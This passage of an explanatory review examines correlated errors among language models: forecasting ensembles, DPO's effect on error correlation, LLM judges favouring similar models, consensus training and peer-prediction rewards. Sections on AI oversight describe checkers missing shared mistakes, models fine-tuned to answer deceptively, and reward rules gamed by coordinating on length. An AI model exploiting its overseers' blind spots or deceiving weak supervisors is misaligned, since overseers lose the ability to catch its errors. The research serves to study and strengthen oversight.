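With ten agents and ρ = 0.70, this is 10/7.3, or about 1.4. With ρ = 0.40, it is 10/4.6, or about 2.2. Dividing the top and bottom by N turns the formula into

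M = 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

As N grows, (1 − ρ)/N approaches zero but remains positive, so M stays below 1/ρ however many agents there are. This limit is 1.43 for ρ = 0.70 and 2.5 for ρ = 0.40.

The result is older than language models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on this number tend to be very low. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, gave an intuitive explanation for Clemen and Winkler's surprising conclusion that an extra expert whose errors correlate with the others' usually adds very little.

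Begin and colleagues warn that the formula assumes equal correlations between all pairs. But Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, proved that even when pairs differ, the formula is exact for the average group of any size if σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ². A bigger limitation is that the formula describes a simple average, whereas a market gives more weight to rich and confident traders.

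To test the ceiling, Begin and colleagues ran markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents. Accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%, and the effective number between 1.41 and 1.48. The flat accuracy is better evidence for the ceiling, because they calculated the effective numbers by putting each market's measured correlation into the theory's own formula. The close match they report between those numbers and the theory is therefore not a separate test.

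### Before and after DPO

Begin and colleagues tested models at several stages of training to find out which step makes their errors so correlated. They used two sizes of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from a group at Princeton. The table compares each model before and after DPO.

The last two columns are percentages calculated from the published correlations and accuracies. If each sample is wrong with probability w and the correlation between two samples' errors is ρ, both are wrong on a share w² + ρw(1 − w) of the questions and both are right on a share (1 − w)² + ρw(1 − w).

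| | Error correlation | Accuracy | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4 → 66.7 | 54 → 62 | 25 → 29 |
| Tulu 3, 70B | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9 → 78.1 | 56 → 74 | 20 → 18 |
| Princeton, 8B | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3 → 58.8 | 34 → 50 | 25 → 32 |

DPO raised the correlation in all three models. The published margins of error are based on only three trials and are probably too narrow, but the increases for Tulu 3 would still be clear if the margins were twice as wide.

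Error correlation can rise without more shared mistakes. For the larger Tulu model, all of the extra agreement was on right answers, and shared mistakes became slightly rarer. For the smaller one, agreement grew on both right and wrong answers. In both models, the share of questions that one sample got right and another got wrong fell from over 20% to about 9%. Those are the questions where a group of samples might outperform a single one. Begin and colleagues didn't report how well a market of each version performed, so it isn't clear whether the gain in individual accuracy made up for the lost variety.

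Reasoning training then raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation only from 0.80 to 0.83, which is within the margin of error. DPO may have left little variation to remove. Supervised fine-tuning, the stage before DPO, probably raised the correlation too, perhaps by almost as much as DPO did. The Llama 3.1 8B base model had a correlation of 0.36, but the comparison is rough because the prompts differed and the base model learned the task from examples in its prompt.

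The increase is largest for the Princeton model, but the evidence there is weakest. The model started at 54.3% accuracy on questions with two options, which is close to guessing. A model that guesses at random on every question has an error correlation of zero, because its samples are unrelated. Part of the increase may therefore reflect a model that stopped guessing. Begin and colleagues argue that the low starting accuracy doesn't affect the increase, since both versions share the same weights up to DPO, but the shared weights only show that DPO caused the increase.

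All of these correlations compare samples from one model. The samples' errors correlate because the model is reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, so the correlation is largely another measure of within-model diversity. Begin and colleagues interpret the increases as evidence that DPO pulls models towards a shared set of preferred outputs, but to show that, they would have needed to compare different models' errors before and after DPO. In Parikh's one-word census, DPO made the smaller Tulu model slightly less likely to give the answer most popular among other models. Forecasting is a very different task, but a model can evidently become more consistent without its answers becoming more like those of other models.

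### Temperature, roles and mixed families

Sampling temperature had about as much effect as DPO. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Llama's error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed its accuracy (71.2% to 69.3%). At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 61.9%. Begin and colleagues conclude that temperature is not the main cause of the correlation, because samples from one model remained more correlated than samples from different models at any temperature that preserved accuracy. But DPO can make a model more confident at a given temperature, so some of its effect may resemble lowering the temperature. If so, raising the temperature after DPO might restore some of the variety.

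Giving the agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number from 1.6 to 2.1. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margin of error. Giving the agents different temperatures lowered the correlation by a similar amount, but accuracy fell to 66.0%.

Mixing model families worked best. Begin and colleagues ran Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models separately, without a market. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between two samples from the same model and 0.40 between two from different families. They estimate that a mixture of Llama and Qwen agents has an effective number of about 2.3. This seems high for ten agents, because with five of each, 20 of the 45 pairs would come from the same model, and the average correlations would give about 1.8.

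Even the correlation between families depends partly on within-model diversity. Let r be the correlation, across questions, between two models' probabilities of being wrong. If their samples are independent on each question, the correlation between their errors is

r × √(ρ₁ρ₂),

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the error correlations within each model. The averages above imply that r is about 0.58. If DPO raised both within-model correlations from 0.56 to 0.80 and left r unchanged, the correlation between the models would rise from 0.33 to 0.47. A test for convergence between models would have to allow for this.

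The two-option format also makes shared errors look worse than they would on many other tasks, because two agents that are both wrong must give the same wrong answer. By contrast, when Qwen and Llama both got one of Yang and colleagues' competition problems wrong, they rarely gave the same answer. The format is realistic for prediction markets, which often have two outcomes. TruthfulQA's questions are less realistic, since they target misconceptions that models may have absorbed from the same text, and none of them is a forecast.

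### Three companies' models and 568 real forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. Each model gave one probability for each of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82, and the paper concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

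These figures are not comparable with the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between families. They use the signed error, p − o, where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters' errors on a question both contain the same o, which makes them correlate even if the forecasts have nothing to do with each other. For unrelated forecasts with equal variance, the correlation is

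Var(o) ÷ (Var(o) + Var(p)).

If half of the events happen, the variance of the outcomes, Var(o), is 0.25. Two programs that each output a random number between 0 and 1 have a forecast variance, Var(p), of 0.083, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75.

The models were much better than random, but the problem remains for skilled forecasters. Suppose that two forecasters each pick the right side three times in four, independently of each other, whatever the outcome, and always give that side a probability of 75%. Their Brier score, the average squared error, is 0.19, close to GPT-4o's 0.18. Their signed errors again have a correlation of 0.75, even though neither is more likely to pick the wrong side when the other does.

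So correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 are weak evidence of shared mistakes. Comparing the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't would remove most of the problem. The models' average errors are more informative. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and this shared bias doesn't contribute to the correlations.

The paper puts the effective number for the three models at about 1.3. At the paper's average correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 1.2 for three models, and 1.3 is the limit however many models are added. Both figures describe what a simple average can achieve, and combining the forecasts another way may achieve much more. If three of the independent forecasters above each give a 75% chance, their average is 75%. But if the odds start out even, each forecast multiplies them by three, so the combined odds are 27 to 1, or 96%.

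Another concern is that the models may have seen the answers in training. The paper repeats the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were confidently right, and finds almost the same average correlation, 0.78. This filter removes only shared successes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, instead kept only questions that resolved after every model's training cutoff. The gap in Brier score between groups of large and small models fell from 36% to 9%, so much of the larger models' apparent skill may have come from knowing the outcomes.

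*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also says that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other studies, which used different questions. Diebold and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between professional economists' errors in forecasting US growth, and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. Like the models' errors, the economists' errors are measured against a shared outcome, so high correlations of this kind are not unique to language models.

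### Comparing models without the shared outcome

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts directly with one another, so shared outcomes could not make them look more alike. On 113 Metaculus questions, the probabilities from GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to those from Gemini 3 Pro. Grok 4 and an open model fine-tuned on forecasting questions differed more. The best team of five forecasts used two from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the team's score by 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the teams on the same questions, so the exact gains are uncertain. The fine-tuned model's results suggest that training on real outcomes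 can leave a model's forecasts less like those of other models.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, had seven models trade in 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then measured how strongly the remainders were correlated between models. Averaging many models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48, so averaging any number of these models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent traders. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and having the same developer made no clear difference. But the remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, so not all of the similarity is shared error.

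In their simulated markets, when the traders had good information, prices followed true value more closely as copies of one model replaced random traders. When every copy instead read commentary saying that the stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors grew with the number of copies, to five to seven times the baseline. None of these markets mixed models from different developers, so they don't show whether a mixture would have been less affected by the false commentary.

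## Models checking other models: what shared errors cost

Developers use language models to grade answers, review code and label training data for other models. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) call this AI oversight and expect people to rely on it more as models improve, because the remaining mistakes get harder for people to find. But a checking model that has the same misconception as the model it checks will miss the resulting mistake.

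Suppose one model gets 10% of its answers wrong, and a second model with the same accuracy checks them by answering the same questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the error correlation is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. When both give the same wrong answer, the check misses the error.

### Why judges overrate models like themselves

Error correlation counts two wrong answers as a match even if the answers differ. Goel and colleagues designed a measure that doesn't, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). For each multiple-choice question, it uses the probabilities that two models assign to the options to work out how likely they are to choose the same one. Let c be the average of this over all questions. The measure compares c with e, the agreement expected from two independent models that spread their wrong answers evenly:

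e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ÷ (n − 1)

CAPA = (c − e) ÷ (1 − e).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and n is the number of options. If two models both average 0.7 on four-option questions, e is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they choose the same option 76% of the time, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Independent models score 0. The baseline treats all questions as equally hard, so Jo and colleagues' objection about difficulty also applies to CAPA.

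Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether judges favour similar models. They had 39 models write free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, and nine judge models marked each answer right or wrong without an answer key. Models more similar to a judge tended to get higher scores from it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores are deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

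A judge doesn't need to recognise its relatives for this to happen. If it believes the same wrong answer, it marks that answer right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. With such a key, the error in a model's score is easy to write down:

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (share of questions where both give the same wrong answer) − (share where the model is right and the judge is wrong).

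If a judge grades a 100-question test by its own answers, accepting 12 wrong answers that it shares with a model and rejecting 5 of the model's right answers, the model's score is 7 points too high. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones. So this kind of judging is least reliable when a model is stronger than its judge, which is when people would most want help evaluating it.

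### Similar supervisors teach less

Similarity also matters when one model's answers become another's training data. In weak-to-strong training, a larger model learns from a smaller model's labels and often outperforms the smaller model. Researchers study this as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves.

Goel and colleagues paired four small supervisors, of one to three billion parameters, with three students of seven to nine billion, and trained every pair on 15 language tasks. The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they learned from the supervisors, which had already trained on the tasks and averaged 79.2%. Students gained more on tasks where their answers had initially differed more from the supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Most of that relationship reflects the accuracy gap between supervisor and student,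 but a clear correlation of −0.35 remains after controlling for the gap.

To find out what the students had learned, Goel and colleagues also trained a version of each student on the true labels. On questions that this version got wrong but the supervisor got right, the weak-to-strong student was right 42.2% of the time. It must have picked up some of the supervisor's knowledge, since even training on the true labels hadn't brought that knowledge out. This fits Hodel and West's suggestion that models have less to teach each other as they converge. Goel and colleagues caution that their results are correlations. To show that similarity itself reduces the gain, they would need to make a model less similar without making it worse.

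### How alike are models' errors?

Kim and colleagues measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a public leaderboard run by Stanford, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with a third if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above chance is expected, because test writers include tempting wrong options that would also attract people. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same developer shared more wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models with different developers and architectures.

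Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger for models with instruction training than for base models, which is consistent with post-training contributing to it, though they call their analysis of causes preliminary.

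Two studies from 2026 tested newer models as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones, compared with 5.8 for human annotators.

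The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the 29 "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not choose.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. Each model chose the better response in 91–93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Two of these models were both wrong on the same pair about 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Five small open models, which were right on about 66% of pairs, had an average error correlation of 0.20.

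Hard questions could produce such a correlation without any shared misconception. When the study adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among frontier models changed only from 0.465 to 0.467. But the adjustment may not have removed the full effect of difficulty, because it estimated difficulty from the small models' errors. Those errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the frontier models' errors, so they are a poor guide to which questions are hard for frontier models.

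### When every model gives the same wrong answer

*LLMs as a Jury* examines how informative agreement is when models do differ. Four models from different developers each solved a problem once, without seeing the others' work, and the most common answer became the panel's answer. On AIME 2024, the panel scored 70.0%, while a vote over 32 samples from one of its members scored 43.3%.

The paper attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. Averaged over five benchmarks, the error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different families. The gap between one model and several appears on all five benchmarks. The smaller gap between the Qwen models and models from different families comes entirely from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. On three of the other four benchmarks, models from different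 families had slightly more correlated errors than the Qwen models did. Using a different model clearly helped in this study, but choosing one from a different developer may not have added much.

No vote can reveal a mistake that the whole panel shares. The shared-error floor is the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* calculates it from four quantities: the number of models M, their average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, and s, the chance that a wrong model gives the one wrong answer that attracts the others. The formula assumes that questions vary in difficulty according to a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, which is wider when ρ is higher. With k = 1/ρ − 1,

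floor = s^M × [(1 − a)k ÷ k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) ÷ (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) ÷ (k + M − 1)].

The product of the bracketed terms is the chance that all M models are wrong, and s^M is the chance that they then all choose the same attractive answer.

For four models with accuracy 0.7, a correlation of 0.47 and s = 0.5, k is 1.13 and the four brackets are 0.30, 0.63, 0.75 and 0.81. Their product, 11.4%, is the share of questions that all four models get wrong. Multiplying it by 0.5⁴ gives a floor of 0.7%. If the correlation rises to 0.8 and s to 0.9, with accuracy unchanged, all four models are wrong on 22.5% of questions and the floor rises to 15%.

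Most of that twentyfold increase comes from s. Raising only the correlation would double the floor to 1.4%, whereas raising only s would take it to 7.5%. So how often the models fail together matters less than whether they then give the same answer. Consensus training on a wrong label might raise both the correlation and s, because it moves models that were wrong in different ways to the same wrong answer.

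In practice, s is hard to measure. The paper estimates it as the share of wrong answers that match the most common wrong answer on each question. If only one model is wrong, its answer counts as the most common by default. That probably explains why the estimate is 0.94 on easy word problems and 0.49 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Real cases of unanimous error

The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. *LLMs as a Jury* describes it as near zero for competition mathematics, but it was 4.0% on the harder problems of OlympiadBench. It was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, where wrong models have at most nine options and often pick the same one. For MMLU-Pro, the formula with a single attractive answer predicted 41%, while a version that allows several predicted 15.5%.

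On GPQA, all four models gave the same answer to 26 of the 198 questions, and the grader scored six of those answers as wrong. Two of the six were correct answers in an unexpected format, which leaves four:

- In a chemistry problem, all the models gave an enthalpy of formation as 1,900 kJ per mole. The answer key had the same quantity per gram, 11.44 kJ.
- In a problem about a distant absorption line, they all associated the line with the familiar 21-centimetre signal of hydrogen. The answer key named the cold atomic gas between the stars.
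- They all made the same assumption about how a particle accelerator works and calculated 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.
- They all identified the right product of a reaction but left out the description of its three-dimensional structure.

The accelerator problem is the best example of a shared misconception, because random arithmetic errors would not have produced the same number four times. The enthalpy answer looks more like a disagreement over units. With so few cases, the true floor on GPQA could easily be 1% or 2%. The panel's overall score of 36.9% also suggests that the grader rejected other correct answers.

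### Why pairwise correlation can't give the whole answer

The formula calculates how often all the models fail from how often pairs of them fail, and that step depends on its assumption about difficulty. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that, without such an assumption, pairwise correlations don't determine the rate at which three or more models all fail. A small example shows why. Suppose three models answer four questions, and these are the models that get each question wrong:

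| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none |
| Case B | only 1 | only 2 | only 3 | all three |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the errors of any two models are uncorrelated. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in case B and on none in case A.

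Chen found that real models are somewhat closer to case B than standard formulas suggest. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers and including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A common statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The gap grew with the number of models, so small panels like the one in *LLMs as a Jury* should be less affected. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and the models may have given different wrong answers.

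How often every model failed depended heavily on the format of the questions. On multiple-choice GPQA questions, at least one model was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of those questions, all the models failed on 10 of them. With options, some model in a large group will probably pick the right one by luck. Multiple choice therefore makes it rarer for all the models to be wrong, but makes them more likely to agree when they are wrong.

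### What happens if models train on their agreement?

*LLMs as a Jury* also used the panel's answers for training. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 grade-school word problems. It was then fine-tuned on up to two solutions per problem that matched the majority answer of three other models. One comparison run instead used solutions that matched the model's own majority answer, and another used solutions that matched the true answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for this model and the larger Qwen2.5-7B base model.

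| | Own majority | Other models' majority | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | +1.5 | +4.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −2.3 | −1.3 | +0.3 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | +9.0 | +8.5 | +10.5 |
| 7B, GSM8K | +3.7 | +5.7 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, training on the other models' consensus produced about four-fifths of the gain from training on true answers, for both model sizes. It beat training on the model's own majority answer only for the smaller model. Each figure comes from a single run, and the noise may be several points. Noise of that size could explain why true answers helped the 7B model least on GSM8K, even though it trained on that set.

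This is good evidence that consensus labels can be useful for training. But the paper reports only accuracy. It doesn't compare the trained model's mistakes with those of the three models that supplied the labels, so it can't show whether training made agreement among the four models less informative.

The worry about such training runs as follows:

1. Agreement between models is evidence that an answer is right, because models that are wrong often give different answers.
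2. Consensus training rewards each model for giving the group's answer, whether or not it is right.
3. On questions where the group is wrong, models that used to disagree learn the same mistake.
4. Their agreement then becomes weaker evidence, both for people who rely on it to find mistakes and for any later round of training.

The evidence for the first two steps is strong. Agreement among the four untrained models was a good guide to the right answer in mathematics, and the reward in consensus training depends on the vote by definition. The fourth step follows if the third is true and happens often enough. Some evidence also suggests that mistakes that survive a vote do harm later. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, wrong labels that had passed a consensus filter weakened a small model's preference for the better response after DPO, at least when a fifth or more of the labels were wrong,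 though the model still picked the better response about as often as before.

The third step is the untested one. Experiments with TTRL showed that single models learn wrong majority answers, and the arithmetic implies that several models trained on a shared label would learn the same wrong answers. But nobody has measured whether consensus training makes *different* models' errors more alike than training on true answers to the same accuracy does. Yang and colleagues came closest, but their agreement figures don't separate shared mistakes from shared right answers.

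Training doesn't always make errors more alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* trained three small judges with GRPO, and the average correlation of their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The test was short, with 100 steps on about 200 pairs with trusted labels, and the direction of the change depended on which models were included. It is weak evidence about the effect of training on a vote, but it shows that a rise in correlation has to be measured rather than assumed.

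### Can higher accuracy make up for it?

One reply is that people care about right answers, and accurate models that fail together may still be wrong less often than varied models that don't. Results on RewardBench support this. The majority vote of the three frontier judges was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with 91.5% for a panel of eleven that mixed frontier models with small open ones, even though the usual formula makes the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges and the mixed panel to 3.8. On a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Both gaps amount to ten pairs or fewer, so neither result is strong evidence.

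Chen's results favour accuracy more clearly. Across all 455 possible trios from a group of fifteen models, a majority vote on a hard test was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because weak models outvoted strong ones. Variety did help among models of similar accuracy, where three different models beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average.

The reply is sound for a vote that produces answers, but weaker for a vote that checks them. Suppose training raises the earlier panel's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9, its correlation from 0.47 to 0.8, and s from 0.5 to 0.9. By the formulas in *LLMs as a Jury*, if ties go to the right answer, the vote's accuracy would rise from 83% to 91%. But the share of questions on which all four models give the same wrong answer would also rise, from 0.7% to 4.5%, so a person who reviews only the split votes would miss about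 six times as many mistakes. Unanimous answers would be wrong 5% of the time instead of 1.5%.

With that correlation and that s, accuracy would have to reach about 98% to bring the floor back to 0.7%. The trained panel's values are invented. Real training might raise accuracy a lot and s only a little, and then the reply would hold for checking too.

### Monoculture in hiring

Similar trade-offs arise when many organisations base decisions on similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 language models scored 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model scored highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview anywhere. When each firm used a different model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used the same model for the same job, they would have picked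 the same people, and 75% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates, so not all of those rejections were unjust.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person, and applicants chose among their offers. Human ratings of some of the CVs showed whether firms hired the best candidates. Firms did worst at this when they all used the same model and best when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those five models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. For applicants, the one benefit of a single shared model was that those who were hired got jobs they liked more, because the same few people received most of the offers and could choose among them.

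Kim and colleagues were testing a theory that Kleinberg and Raghavan published in 2021. Suppose two firms choose from the same applicants, and a screening algorithm is slightly more accurate than either firm's own staff. Each firm gains by adopting it. But once both use it, an applicant it underrates loses both chances, and neither firm benefits from a second opinion. Together, the firms can end up with worse hires than if both had relied on their staff. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) write in *Monoculture Robust Learning* that shared scoring can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce overall welfare. The theory shows only that this can happen, and firms in the simulation did well with accurate models that were similar but not identical.

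### Can developers build models that fail differently?

Cohen and colleagues asked whether a developer with only one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person. They found that the answer depends on why the models fail.

Training more models doesn't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose a group makes up one in 1,000 applicants. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on the sample must make predictions about the group without any data on it. To get that chance below 1%, the developer needs a sample of about 4,600 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance that all the models fail on a particular person to γ requires a dataset larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ), whatever the training method.

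If the failures instead come from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples, several runs on the same data can help. The guarantee applies to training methods whose predictions depend more on those random choices than on which sample they happen to get. More exactly, if a developer fixes the random choices and trains on two different samples, the two models must make the same prediction about a person with probability at least 1 − r. Let q be the chance that a single run misjudges that person, and suppose it is below one half. Then, for at least a share 1 − √r of samples, the chance that m separate runs all misjudge the person is at most

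(2q + √r)^m.

With q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, all five runs fail together at most 0.24% of the time, for at least 90% of samples. A stable training method helps produce varied models because stability means a typical sample isn't the cause of a mistake, so a run with new random choices has a real chance of avoiding it.

Such methods need a lot of data, and Cohen and colleagues say it is usually more efficient to train each model on a separate part of the dataset. The models' samples are then independent, so if each model fails with probability q, all m models fail with probability q^m. But q may be higher than for a model trained on the whole dataset, because each model sees less data.

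These results cover yes-or-no predictions by models trained from scratch, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work. Language models also learn from overlapping web text, so it is hard to give each one separate data. Even if developers managed it, training on consensus labels would make the models depend on one another again. A model that had learned about a rare group from its own data would be trained to give the majority's answer, even though the majority's training data might not have included anyone from that group.

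## Training on peers' answers without rewarding agreement itself

In consensus training, a model learns from other models' answers and gets a reward for matching them. Either the answers or the reward could make models more alike. If the reward is the main cause, developers could avoid this by rewarding something else while still letting models learn from each other.

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, kept the learning and removed the reward for matching. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base side by side on competition mathematics, with an answer key. They compared three ways of sharing:

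- Each model trained on all of the other's answers as well as its own.
- Each trained only on its own answers, but the training program scored them partly against the other model's rewards.
- When all five of a model's attempts at a problem failed, it also trained on one of the other model's correct solutions, if there was one.

Pooling all the answers lowered the stronger model's entropy below that of the same model trained alone. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Sharing only rewards barely changed entropy, while sharing only missing solutions kept it level or raised it slightly and gave the best average accuracy. So learning from another model can narrow a model's answers even when agreement isn't rewarded, though it doesn't always.

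These results come from one run per training method, and entropy doesn't measure whether the two models became more alike. A model that borrows a solution from the other gains an approach it lacked, but both models may then use that approach.

### Rewarding prediction instead of agreement

Peer prediction comes from research on how to pay people for reviews or grades that nobody can check. Applied to language models, it rewards a model when knowing its answer makes another model's answer easier to predict.

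Suppose two models judge whether solutions are correct, and half of the solutions are. Each model is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both answer "yes" 34% of the time, both answer "no" 34% of the time, and they disagree 32% of the time. The table shows the average reward per question under four reward rules if both models follow the same strategy.

| | Agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Mutual information, in bits | Determinant |
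|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Always say "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Say "yes" to the longer half | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |

If both models always say "yes", they always match and earn the full agreement reward. Mutual information instead averages

log [ P(second answer, given the first) ÷ P(second answer) ].

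The second model's "yes" was already certain, so learning the first model's answer adds nothing. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

The second column shows a simpler rule, correlated agreement, which rewards matches on the same task and penalises matches on unrelated ones (*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, 2022). *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) shows that under this rule no equilibrium earns a higher reward than honesty, and that strategies that ignore the task earn strictly less.

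The table's last row shows a harder problem. Judging by length takes no understanding, but it makes the models' answers vary together perfectly, so it gets a higher reward than honesty under every rule. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied this problem in the case of students who grade each other's essays and could coordinate on length or grammar without reading closely. They proved that, if graders share such a low-effort signal, no rule based only on their reports, without knowledge of how the signals are distributed, can guarantee that honesty gets the highest reward. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) mentions a partial remedy based on conditional mutual information, which would reward only what an answer adds beyond the low-effort signal but requires knowing what that signal is.

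### Small models that score larger ones

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. Several participants answer a question. A separate model, which they call the expert, then scores each answer:

1. The expert calculates how probable it finds another participant's answer, without help.
2. It reads the answer being scored and calculates that probability again.
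3. The score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.
4. The program repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert, and adds up the scores.

If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for another answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the score is +0.92. If reading it lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −0.69. The expert needs no answer key and can be much weaker than the participants.

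For the training test, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then generated new answers with four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and scored the answers with an expert model with 135 million parameters. Training with DPO on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers recovered most of the lost accuracy. This worked better than DPO on a judge model's quality ratings, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

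Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could tell honest participants from deceptive ones. Judge models did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100 times. The researchers explain that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so it relies more on what it reads, and a misleading answer harms its predictions more.

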